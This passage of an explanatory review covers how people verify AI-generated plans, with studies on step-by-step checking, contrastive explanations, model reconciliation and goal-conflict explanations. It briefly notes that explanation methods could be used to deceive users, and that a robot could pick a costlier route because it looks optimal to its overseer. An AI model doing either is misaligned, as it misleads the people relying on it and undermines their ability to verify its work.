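Neither the system's accuracy nor the reviewer's changes across the three rows, but a reviewer who misses an error in one of 67 single choices would miss one in about a quarter of 20-step plans. To bring the 20-step risk down to the single-choice level of 1.5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 98.5% of the wrong steps.

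False alarms add up in the same way. If the reviewer also objects to 5% of correct steps, the chance of at least one objection to a fully correct plan is 22.6% for five steps and 64.2% for 20. Checking a longer plan can therefore increase both overreliance and underreliance.

The calculation treats each step as right or wrong by itself, so it leaves out dependence between steps. Any two steps may conflict, and a plan of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five steps and 190 for 20. If one pair in a thousand conflicts, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict is about 1% for five steps and 17% for 20. A reviewer who judges each step alone will find none of these conflicts.

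She doesn't have to compare all 190 pairs, though. If she keeps an accurate list of what is true after each step, as in the method for checking validity, she needs only 20 checks, because the list includes the effects of all the earlier steps. Keeping the list accurate is easy for a computer but harder for a person, who has to remember at step 17 that step 4 used up the only free weekend.

Errors that share a cause can be easier or harder to catch than independent ones. Suppose a system misreads the moving date in 5% of plans, which makes all five steps wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is still wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer with a separate 70% chance of noticing each wrong step would notice at least one in 99.8% of the bad plans, which is enough to make her look again. But if she has the wrong date in her own diary, she will notice nothing, and all the bad plans will get through.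 The share of plans with an unnoticed error could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 5%, compared with 7.3% in the table, depending on whether she has an independent source for the date.

### Checking step by step

A natural response is to have people check each step before they judge the whole. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* tested this with 233 online participants, who decided whether ten factual claims were true. Each claim combined three smaller ones. For example, one claim was that GATS, a trade agreement, is a treaty, that its makers intended it to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. A language model split each claim into its smaller claims, and a second model judged each of these using passages from Wikipedia. The AI's final advice was right on seven of the ten claims and wrong on three.

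All participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- The advice-only group judged each claim as a whole and then saw only the AI's final answer.
- The steps-shown group did the same but also saw the AI's sub-facts and its verdict on each.
- The step-by-step group judged every sub-fact themselves before they saw the AI's verdicts and final answer.
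- The document-rating group worked step by step and also rated how useful each passage was.

The results did not support the researchers' prediction, made before collecting any data, that working step by step would lead to more appropriate reliance than judging the claim as a whole. The first column below gives the published accuracy, and the other two give averages of the published figures for individual claims.

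| Group | All ten claims | Seven claims with right advice | Three claims with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Steps shown | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Step by step | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Document rating | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Overall, the advice-only group was the most accurate, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers conclude that working step by step can still do better when the AI's advice is misleading. It did clearly better than showing people the AI's steps without having them do the work, but its average on the three misleading claims was the same as with advice alone.

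The results behind that average varied widely by claim. On a claim about a moth species, 25.8% of the step-by-step group answered correctly, against 9.3% of the advice-only group. On a claim about a group of emigrants, the figures were 62.9% and 59.3%. On a claim about the company that ran the Orient Express, the step-by-step group did much worse, at 14.5% against 33.3%. The AI had misjudged one sub-fact in each of the first two claims and two in the third.

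A simpler explanation for the pattern may be that splitting the claims mainly made people readier to answer "false". A combined claim is false if any part of it is false, so a person who examines three parts has three chances to find something doubtful, even when the whole claim is true. The claims about the moth and the emigrants were false, while the one about the Orient Express was true. Across all ten claims, the step-by-step group was about three percentage points more accurate than the advice-only group on the five false claims and about 12 points less accurate on the five true ones. These results fit the explanation, but ten claims are too few to settle it.

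Participants who worked step by step, with or without the ratings, judged 73% of the sub-facts correctly on average. If their errors were independent, they would have judged all three sub-facts correctly on only 39% of claims (0.73³). The researchers split these participants into halves by their accuracy on the sub-facts. The more accurate half got 70% of the final answers right and the other half 58%, because the more accurate half more often accepted right advice after a wrong first answer. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the two halves were almost equally likely to keep a right first answer (56% and 55%), so careful work on the steps did not make participants more resistant to bad advice. The comparison also can't separate the effect of careful work from the effect of ability, since people who are good at judging sub-facts are probably good at judging whole claims.

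Showing people the AI's steps made them more likely to abandon a correct answer. When participants' first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the advice-only group kept their answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 47% for the steps-shown group and 65% for the step-by-step group. Having people do the steps themselves seems to undo much of the harm from showing them the AI's version, a more modest benefit than making people better at finding errors.

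Participants who rated the documents judged the sub-facts less accurately than those who worked step by step without ratings, although the researchers had added the ratings to encourage reflection and expected them to improve accuracy. Each participant had 90 passages to rate, three for each of three sub-facts on ten claims, and the group reported significantly more mental effort than the others. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer only 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that the extra load outweighed any benefit from thinking harder, and that people who had become less sure of themselves relied more on the AI.

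Other ways of dividing up a task may work better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which users could more easily verify and steer the result of a data analysis when the analysis was split into subgoals and assumptions they could edit. These users could change a faulty part, while the fact-checkers could only judge the parts they were given.

### What fact-checking can show about planning

A combined claim is false if any part of it is false, just as a plan is invalid if any action in it is impossible. The experiment shows that when people have to make several judgements and combine them, their small errors accumulate, the extra checking can tire them, and they may reject something sound because they misjudged one part of it.

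It shows much less about dependence between parts. The researchers point out that the sub-facts were largely independent and call for studies of tasks in which they are not. Whether GATS is a treaty doesn't change what the next sub-fact means, and a participant could check the three in any order. In a plan, the second step may be possible only because of the first. Checking step by step might help more there, because people would notice conflicts that they miss when they look at the whole plan. It might help less if people approve each step without comparing it with the others.

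The task also lacked the other features of plans. Nothing in it was irreversible, no goals competed, and every claim had a fixed answer that didn't depend on chance or on the participant's wishes. Participants received the relevant passages, although for two claims these were not enough to settle one of the sub-facts. People checking a plan, by contrast, often have to work out which facts they need before they can look for them.

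### Deciding first is a different thing

Research on AI advice also uses words such as "sequential" and "two-step" for a procedure in which people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes a "sequential" approach to two well-known brain teasers. Participants could first try each problem alone and then had to answer it with help from ChatGPT. Their first answer did not change the problem they faced the second time. In a task with several phases, the parts of the problem itself are linked, whether the user sees the AI's advice early or late.

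The two ideas are easy to confuse because both slow people down and might reduce overreliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested the decide-first procedure on single choices. They asked 300 people to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, exam results and background information, and 298 completed the study. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. In each group, about half also saw the three features that best supported the AI's prediction.

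The abstract reports no evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduces overreliance, but in the detailed results, people who decided first accepted wrong advice significantly more often (β = 0.46, p = .001). The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Participants who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice. Final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the AI's alone.

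The increase surprised Spillner and colleagues. They had thought uninterested participants might stick to their first choice, which would have made deciding first look better than it was. Instead, people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion, even when it was wrong. The study does not explain why. The stakes were imaginary and only four cases had wrong advice, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

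Earlier results are mixed on whether making people think before they accept an AI's advice reduces its influence. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which deciding first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had made their own judgement first. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, using three methods of making people think before accepting advice, none of which reduced the AI's influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews, and people who had read the reviews first often did not change their opinion. That study measured influence, and reducing influence is a benefit only if the summary is wrong.

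None of these results shows how deciding first would affect how people check a plan. The student records were not linked, so there were no conflicts between cases for participants to notice. Someone who first worked out a whole plan of her own would know its constraints well, which might help her notice such conflicts, but she would lose much of the benefit of asking an AI.

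## What do users need in order to judge whether a plan works and whether it is the best one?

Users who haven't worked out their own plan have to check the recommended one with whatever information comes with it. To tell whether it works, they need to know what each action requires and whether something meets that requirement. To tell whether it is the best plan, they also need to know about plans the system did not recommend. An itinerary lists bookings, times and prices, which are only part of this information.

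Planning researchers have tried to supply the rest of what users need with causal links, contrastive explanations and model reconciliation. The business trip, which has a budget of €390, can illustrate all three methods. The cheapest itinerary that works costs €355. It combines the late train, which arrives at 23:40, with the €170 hotel, whose front desk is open all night.

### Causal links

A causal link connects two actions through a fact that the first makes true and the second needs. No action in between may make the fact false again. In the notation for checking a plan, action *a*ᵢ supplies fact *p* to a later action *a*ₖ if *p* is in both add(*a*ᵢ) and pre(*a*ₖ), and no action between them has *p* in its del set. Facts that are true from the start, such as a hotel's opening hours, count as supplied by the starting situation. The €355 itinerary has these links, among others:

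| Supplied by | Fact | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Late train | She is in the city at 23:40 | Hotel check-in |
| Starting situation | The hotel desk is open at 23:40 | Hotel check-in |
| Hotel stay | She is near the client's office in the morning | 09:00 meeting |
| Hire car | She has a car at 13:00 | Site visit |

To check validity, the traveller looks for requirements that nothing supplies. The €325 itinerary requires an open desk at 23:40, but the cheaper hotel's desk closes at 23:00. She also looks for steps that break a link. If she hired a car but had to return it at noon, she would have no car for the site visit. A plan is valid when every precondition and every part of the goal has an unbroken link. She could get the same answer by going through the actions with a running list of facts, but with the links she can find the earlier step that matters without remembering everything that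 has happened so far.

Causal links also help users a little in judging whether a plan is optimal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proves that every action in an optimal plan must supply at least one link. If an action supplies none, the plan works without it and costs less. For example, if the client replaces the site visit with a video call, the traveller no longer needs the hire car and can save €60. But a plan can pass this test without being the best. Every booking in the €370 itinerary has a purpose, yet a cheaper itinerary exists.

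### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not that one?" by working out what the other plan would involve. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, describe a procedure with four steps. On the trip, it would go like this:

1. The traveller asks why the plan uses the €170 hotel rather than the €140 one.
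2. The system turns her question into a constraint, that the plan must use the €140 hotel.
3. It adds the constraint to its description of the trip and leaves everything else unchanged.
4. The planner solves this hypothetical problem, and the traveller sees the new plan next to the original, with the costs and differences marked.

The new plan costs €370. Although the hotel is cheaper, the whole trip costs €15 more because she has to take the early train to arrive before the desk closes. She may prefer this plan anyway, since it gets her to bed earlier. She can also add more constraints. If she insists on both the €140 hotel and the late train, the planner will find no plan. She then knows that the two can't be combined, but not why.

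A single question can rule out many alternatives. If €370 is the lowest price of any itinerary with the €140 hotel, she needn't consider other itineraries with that hotel. This holds only if the planner really found the cheapest one. Krarup and colleagues gave their planner a few minutes for each problem and did not know how close its plans were to optimal, so an alternative may look worse than it is.

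*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies problems that mix separate choices with continuously changing quantities, such as a water level. No method can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists, so when the planner returns nothing, the user can't tell whether her alternative is impossible or the planner failed to find a plan that exists.

The procedure is easy to add because it reuses the planner that made the original plan. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) had already proposed building it as a wrapper around existing planning systems. On every problem Krarup and colleagues tested, the median answer took less than four seconds longer to compute than the original plan, although one answer took nearly two minutes longer.

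People do ask questions that this procedure can answer. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of plans from three planning problems and collected 168 questions, of which they classed 151 (90%) as contrastive. But the largest group, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used". Such questions can leave unclear which alternative the person has in mind. In a story the paper retells, the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. His answer explained why he chose banks over other targets, but the questioner may have wanted to know why he was a robber. Similarly, a traveller who asks "why the hire car?" may want to compare it with a taxi, in which case a plan with no transport wouldn't help her.

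People seem less inclined to compare a plan with one of their own. In *RADAR-X* (2022), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery problem before seeing the system's suggestion. Of the 32 who then wanted an explanation, 12 (38%) asked why the system had not suggested their plan, and the other 20 asked why it had suggested its own. Much of the gap between this 38% and Krarup and colleagues' 90% probably exists because Krarup and colleagues also counted questions that left the alternative unstated. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that the students had no stake in the result, and they expect experts planning real missions to defend their own ideas more often.

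### Model reconciliation

A good plan can look bad to a user who is mistaken about the task. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains the plan by correcting the user's mistakes. A model here is a description of the task, covering the starting situation, the goal, and the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs.

Let *M*ᴿ be the system's model (R stands for robot), *M*ᴴ the user's model and π the recommended plan. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of the plan according to model *M*, and is infinite if the plan doesn't work in that model. *C*_min(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The recommended plan is optimal in the system's model, so *C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*_min(*M*ᴿ). The problem is to find the smallest set of corrections *E* for which

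*C*(π, *M*ᴴ + *E*) = *C*_min(*M*ᴴ + *E*)

Each correction has to bring the user's model into line with the system's on one point.

Suppose the traveller wrongly believes that the €140 hotel has a night desk and that the train home costs €60 instead of €80. She would then calculate that the recommended itinerary costs €335, while the late train with the cheaper hotel costs only €305. The method tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, until the recommended plan comes out cheapest. Correcting the fare alone doesn't help, because it adds €20 to both totals. Telling her that the cheaper hotel's desk closes at 23:00 is enough, because it rules out the €305 itinerary and the next cheapest alternative costs €350. The method leaves her mistake about the fare uncorrected, since it doesn't affect the choice.

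This smallest sufficient explanation has two simpler alternatives. One lists every difference between the models, so the traveller would learn about both the fare and the desk. The other lists only differences that concern actions in the recommended plan. She would learn the correct fare but not the desk's closing time, because the plan doesn't use that hotel. This second kind of explanation can show that the plan works, but it may not show why the plan is the best, because the reason may be a flaw in another plan.

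A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the body, but the user knows none of this and wonders why the robot doesn't simply pick up the block and go. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered body, the plan will seem to lack a step. A longer explanation, which includes the fact that tucking the arm lowers the body, would prevent this.

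Finding the smallest set of corrections can take a long time, because ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). In the 2017 tests on block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

The method also requires information about what the user believes, which a booking system usually lacks. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) avoids this requirement by training a model on people's reactions to predict which messages make a robot's behaviour understandable. In one case, the model predicted that users would accept the robot's detour to an inspection station after reading only that fragile boxes need inspection there, since they could work out that the box must be fragile.

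The assumption that a user with correct beliefs can work out the optimal plan herself is harder to avoid. It holds when the traveller has four itineraries to compare, but with thousands she could have all the facts right and still be unable to confirm that no better one exists.

### The floor-map experiments

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran the early tests of model reconciliation with people in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They knew of no earlier study that had tried the 2017 method on people. In their search-and-rescue scenario, a robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander follows from outside with an old floor map. Rubble has blocked some paths and collapsed walls may have opened others, so the robot's best route can look odd on the commander's map.

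In the first experiment, 22 participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map to justify 12 routes. Twelve participants were free to explain as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the smallest sufficient set of corrections. Participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some notes compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative, in effect combining model reconciliation with a contrastive explanation.

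The second experiment had 27 participants play the commander. On each of 12 maps, they saw a proposed route and had to say whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They could ask for an explanation, which corrected their map. Each explanation gave a randomly chosen type of correction, either the smallest sufficient set, all the corrections, or only those that concerned the route itself. On some maps, the proposed route suited the commander's uncorrected map better and needed a shorter explanation or none. Participants gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for an explanation. Passing did not change their score.

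The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". The correct choice depended on the explanation. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both figures), corrections to the route alone could not prove that the route was the best, so the correct answer was only that it worked. The score therefore measured whether people drew the conclusion their information supported, and they seem to have noticed when that information was incomplete.

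The experiment is much weaker evidence that people can catch a bad plan. The researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, but showed only possible ones. The results also cover only people who had asked for an explanation, so they don't show how well people would judge the same routes without one.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged cautious play, and to people being imperfect planners. This suggests that correct beliefs aren't always enough for a person to recognise an optimal plan, even on a small map.

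A robot can also avoid having to explain its route by choosing one that looks optimal to the commander. In the study, such routes had an average cost of 16 in the robot's model, compared with 5.5 for its best routes. A plan that users see no reason to question may therefore be much worse than one that needs explaining.

### Persuasion and verification

An explanation persuades people if it makes them more willing to accept a plan, and it helps them verify plans if it makes them more likely to accept sound ones and reject faulty ones. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if some of its plans are faulty.

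The students in the *RADAR-X* study saw a suggestion that looked impossible because the researchers had withheld two facts about the task. Those who asked why the system had chosen its own plan received both facts at once, and 42% of them accepted the suggestion. Those who asked about their own plan received one fact and could then ask for the second. Of those who received the facts in two steps, 83% accepted the suggestion. Valmeekam and colleagues think too much information at once may be hard to take in.

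That may be right, but the students chose their own question, so the groups could have differed from the start. The figures are also hard to interpret, because 42% doesn't match a whole number of the 20 people who asked about the system's plan. More importantly, accepting the suggestion was always the right decision. The same two-step presentation might have persuaded just as many people to accept a faulty plan.

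This is a practical worry with model reconciliation, because the traveller accepts the €355 itinerary once she believes that the cheaper hotel closes its desk at 23:00, whether or not that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that a planner could deceive people if its explanations didn't have to match its own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) discusses how such methods can be used for lies as well as honest explanations. The traveller verifies the plan only when she checks the closing time, for instance on the hotel's website.

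In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 online participants to judge plans for Gripper, a standard planning problem in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accuracy. One planner, a classical search program called Fast Downward, was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after an intervention, which differed between planners.

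| Planner | Correct judgements out of 2 | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from language model alone | No significant difference from language model alone |
| Language model with refinement | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

With the language model alone, participants judged 76% of the plans correctly, deciding on each plan before they learned whether it was right. Accepting every plan would have given only 50%, so this is good evidence that many people can check a short plan by hand. Participants also misjudged 12% of the classical planner's plans, all of which were right, so they did not simply follow the planner's reputation.

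Explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 88% (p = .020), but the researchers wrote them by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, which action was impossible or which ball was in the wrong room. Participants who read these explanations before accepting or rejecting a plan were still wrong about 12% of the time. The improvement shows that people make better decisions when a reliable source tells them what is wrong. An explanation from the language model itself could have been mistaken, and the study didn't test how participants would respond to a mistaken explanation.

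The refinement feature let participants pick one of two steps, and the model rewrote the rest of the plan from there. The new plan could still be wrong. Compared with the language model alone, accuracy was slightly lower and trust slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that a revised plan was a corrected one. The study, with 30 participants and two plans per planner, was too small to confirm this.

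Trust was more closely related to the planners' record than to their explanations. It rose significantly for the classical planner after participants learned that its plans were right, and barely changed for the language model. Explanations improved decisions but had no detectable effect on trust, so here too a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

### Watching a simulated run

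A person can watch a simulation of the plan instead of reading about preconditions. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that turns a robot's scan of its surroundings into a simulated scene and runs the plan there. In an experiment, 93 people predicted whether robot plans would succeed. For each plan, they saw a photograph of the scene and either a video of the simulated run or, for comparison, a video of the scanned scene.

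A plan can be invalid in two ways, and the study tested both. In an execution failure, the robot can't carry out one of its actions because a precondition isn't met. In an outcome failure, it carries out every action but doesn't reach the goal. When people watched the simulation, their accuracy improved on questions about both types of failure, but only the improvement for execution failures (up to 18% on average) was statistically significant.

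One plan to put a mug in the fridge failed during execution. The robot picked up the mug and then couldn't open the door because it had only one arm. Participants knew this, but Gauthier and colleagues suspect that many pictured the task as a person with two hands would do it. A simulation can correct this mistake even if no one thinks to check whether the robot has a free hand.

The simulation could also display an error message when an action failed, which is why the researchers expected a strong effect. As in the Gripper study, part of the benefit may have come from giving people the answer. No such message appears when every action succeeds but the plan misses the goal, so the viewer has to compare the final scene with the goal herself. But there is little evidence on this point, because the two outcome questions included only one plan that failed.

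The simulator also makes some outcomes hard to judge, because it shows objects moving but records other changes only as text. If a plan is meant to slice an onion, the viewer still sees a whole onion at the end.

Execution failures are also easier for software to remove before a person sees the plan. When GPT-5 received the simulator's failure reports and comments from a second language model that judged the results, its share of successful plans rose from 24% to 88%. In one task, however, the second model wrongly rejected plans for a tower of blocks because the tower wasn't inside a box, which nobody had asked for. If software catches most impossible actions, a larger share of the remaining errors will concern what the user wanted, and the simulation helped people less with those.

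### When the system's model is wrong

All these methods assume that the system's description of the task is true. The causal links come from its list of preconditions, the planner uses the same data to answer contrastive questions, and model reconciliation only moves the user's beliefs towards the system's. Suppose that last month the €140 hotel began staffing its desk all night, and the traveller knows this because she stayed there. A system with old data will tell her she is wrong, and if she believes it, she will pay €355 for a trip that could have cost €325. Simulations have the same problem, and Gauthier and colleagues recall an old saying among roboticists that they are "doomed to succeed".

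Chakraborti and colleagues give a partial reply in the 2017 paper, which is that the user can argue for changing the system's model instead of accepting a correction. This is better than an explanation that only highlights words, because the disagreement is then about one fact, the desk's opening hours, and a phone call can settle it. The reply works only if the user has some reason to doubt the correction or the time to check it.

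Users can also check the model before relying on any plan made with it. Krarup and colleagues describe this happening when engineers automated drilling. At first, users mostly asked about the model as a whole, to make sure it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions. This checking is more worthwhile for a drilling company that makes many plans with the same model than for a traveller who uses a booking assistant twice a year.

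Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a specified model of the task, and intend it for fields such as naval and space missions, where such models exist. An itinerary written by a language model may not come with an explicit list of preconditions to inspect, so somebody has to build one separately, as *PerceptTwin* does from a scan and a set of rules about what a robot can do.

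None of these replies covers a fact that is missing from both models. If neither the system nor the traveller knows that the cheaper hotel closes its desk, the €325 itinerary is optimal in both models, so the smallest set of corrections is empty and every answer to a contrastive question leaves out the closure. Causal links give her a slightly better chance of noticing the gap, because a written list of what check-in requires may prompt her to ask what else it requires.

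## What do users need when a plan cannot meet every goal?

Even when all the facts are right, a user may want more than any plan can give her. If time or money rules out some of her goals, the system has to choose which to leave out, and a valid plan can still leave out the wrong one. Only the user can say which goal she would rather give up, so she has to check the trade-off herself. To do that, she needs to know which other goals she would have to give up to include each missing one.

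Researchers call this oversubscription planning. A valid plan must achieve every hard goal and stay within a cost limit, while soft goals are desirable but optional. Suppose the traveller is planning a weekend away with €300. The train and hotel are hard goals and cost €200, which leaves €100 for four soft goals that would cost €140 together: a museum (€20), a boat tour (€30), a dinner (€40) and a concert (€50). The system recommends the museum, the boat tour and the dinner, which are the three cheapest. This plan is valid, but it leaves out the concert, which may have been her main reason for going.

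### Plan-property dependencies

A plan property is a statement that is true or false of a whole plan, such as "the plan includes the concert" or "the museum comes before dinner". A plan-property dependency is a relation between such statements that holds for every valid plan. In the simplest case, no valid plan satisfies both *p* and *q*. If the user asks why the plan does not satisfy *p*, the answer is "because then we would have to give up *q*". Dependencies can also hold between sets of properties. A set *X* excludes a set *Y* if every valid plan that satisfies all of *X* misses at least one property in *Y*.

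The traveller can have any two of the things she wants, because even the most expensive pair costs only €90, but conflicts appear when she wants three.

| Wishes | Cost | Within €100? |
|---|---|---|
| Museum, boat tour, dinner | €90 | Yes |
| Museum, boat tour, concert | €100 | Yes |
| Museum, dinner, concert | €110 | No |
| Boat tour, dinner, concert | €120 | No |

The two combinations that fail are minimal conflicts because she can't have all three wishes in either one, but she can have any two of the three. She can't have all four wishes either, but the full set isn't a minimal conflict because it contains these smaller conflicts.

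Now she asks why the plan leaves out the concert. Both conflicts include it, so if she goes to the concert, she can't combine the dinner with either the museum or the boat tour. To fit the concert in, she has to resolve both conflicts. She can drop the dinner, which brings the cost of her wishes to exactly €100, or drop both the museum and the boat tour. Dropping only the museum won't work, because the other three wishes cost €120.

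If she prefers the concert to the dinner, she now knows that the recommended plan is wrong for her and which change would fix it. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues point out in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* that a contrastive explanation usually compares the plan with one alternative. A dependency instead covers every plan that includes the concert, so if the prices are correct, she doesn't have to wonder whether a cleverer itinerary would fit everything in.

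### The first large test

In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, reported the first large test of whether these answers help people, after a smaller version with 40 participants per task. They built a web tool in which a user ticks the wishes that the next plan must satisfy. The tool produces a plan, the user can ask about it, and then she changes her selection and tries again. It gives three kinds of answer:

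- If a missing wish conflicts with the ticked ones, the tool lists what the user would have to give up.
- If the missing wish is compatible with the ticked ones, the tool replies that the plan could include it after all.
- If the ticked wishes conflict with each other, so that no plan exists, the tool lists the minimal conflicts among them.

The second answer is useful because the planner plans only for the ticked wishes and may leave out others unnecessarily. But users need to read it carefully. If the traveller had ticked only the museum, the tool would show that she could add the concert, even if that meant losing the dinner that her current plan happens to include.

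Participants worked on three planning tasks: a parent's afternoon of driving relatives to activities and shopping, parcel deliveries with limited fuel, and a Mars rover's work with limited power and time. The researchers made sure that most conflicts involved more than two wishes, because people easily spot and remember conflicting pairs.

Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high total. The study measured trade-off quality by the highest total each participant had reached so far, over up to 30 minutes. The planner and the explanations did not use the points, so participants had to combine what they learned about conflicts with the value of each wish. For each task, 50 people could ask questions and 50 used the same tool without that option.

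| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | *p* at 9 min | *p* at 18 min | *p* at 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deliveries | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The *p*-values compare the two groups' average totals. The group with explanations was ahead on average in all three tasks, and its lead was statistically significant throughout the family task and from 15 minutes onwards in the delivery task. In the rover task, it progressed faster at first, but the other group nearly caught up. Participants who had used the tool before did better on the rover task than newcomers, so experience may matter for that task. But even among experienced users, the advantage of having explanations was not significant.

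The comparison probably overstates how much the explanations helped. Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, which excluded a quarter of first-time users. Those people may have been less motivated, and the researchers could not identify similar people in the other group. The three results are also not independent, because about half the participants did all three tasks, always with the same version of the tool.

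The experiment shows that people can use correct information about conflicts to find better trade-offs. Because the software calculated the conflicts exactly, the experiment didn't test whether people would notice an incorrect one. Participants also knew what every wish was worth, while a real traveller may only find out how much she wants to go to the concert when she learns that she would have to miss the dinner.

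When participants without explanations were asked what help they would have liked, 16% of their answers concerned dependencies between wishes and 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a child could leave a guitar at the music lesson. A list of conflicts does not answer questions about the rules. It shows that two activities are incompatible, but a user who suspects a mistake needs to know which opening time or driving rule makes them so.

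### A language model as translator

The 2022 tool offered fixed questions and fixed answers. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that let people type questions in their own words. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question into one of six formal types, and conventional planning software found the conflicts between goals. The language model then put the result into ordinary sentences. For example, the answer to "How can I find time to cook dinner?" might be that the user would have to cancel the sports match. The model also suggested questions, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any.

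The researchers compared this interface with fixed templates in a study of 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. Participants chose from 19 activities with 224 minimal conflicts, and the best selection was worth 27 points. This selection left out a drink with friends, although no activity was worth more. The drink overlapped with the parent's sports session and with the hour for driving the children from training to their music lessons. Choosing the most valuable activities first, a fairly common strategy in the 2022 experiment, would have missed the best plan.

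| | Language model (66 people) | Fixed templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Scores did not differ significantly, but people rated the language-model interface as significantly more helpful. They typed or picked half as many questions with it, but one question, such as whether any other activity would fit, could trigger many separate checks.

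In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (*r* = 0.328), but the template group showed no such relation. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the conversation helps those who engage with it. More capable or determined participants could equally have asked more questions and scored higher anyway. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either interface helped.

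### Errors in translation

Translation adds new ways for a correct calculation to mislead the user. For example, the language model can misunderstand the question. Suppose the traveller asks, "Can I do the concert?", meaning "instead of dinner". The system assumes that a "can" question is about adding to the current plan without removing anything, so the correct answer is no. If she doesn't notice the assumption, she will give up on a swap that fits her budget.

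The model can also misstate the answer. To add the concert, the traveller must drop either the dinner or both the museum and the boat tour. A summary that tells her to drop "the museum or the dinner" sounds similar, but dropping only the museum would leave her €20 over budget. When there are hundreds of conflicts, the model has to select and condense them, and the user can't easily tell what it has left out.

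A third source of error is the translation of a user's new wishes. "Museum before dinner" might mean that the user wants both in that order, or only that the museum must come first if she does both. A plan with dinner but no museum satisfies only the second meaning.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the participants' questions by hand and found that the model had identified both the type and the subject correctly in 91. In most of the failures, it responded with an unnecessary clarifying question or answered from the earlier conversation when a new calculation was needed. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the translated answers, and they switched off the translation of new wishes so that everyone would have the same task. Participants saw only which activities each plan included, not the plans themselves, so they could not have checked an answer against a timetable.

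The interface shows how it has interpreted a question before answering, so the user has a fair chance of catching a misreading. She has no similar way to catch a bad summary of the answer unless she can also see the original list of conflicts.

### Rules that software can check

A user can also turn her wishes into explicit rules and have software test each plan against them. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, built such a system around GPT-4. It works in five steps:

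1. The user describes what she wants, and the language model drafts a plan.
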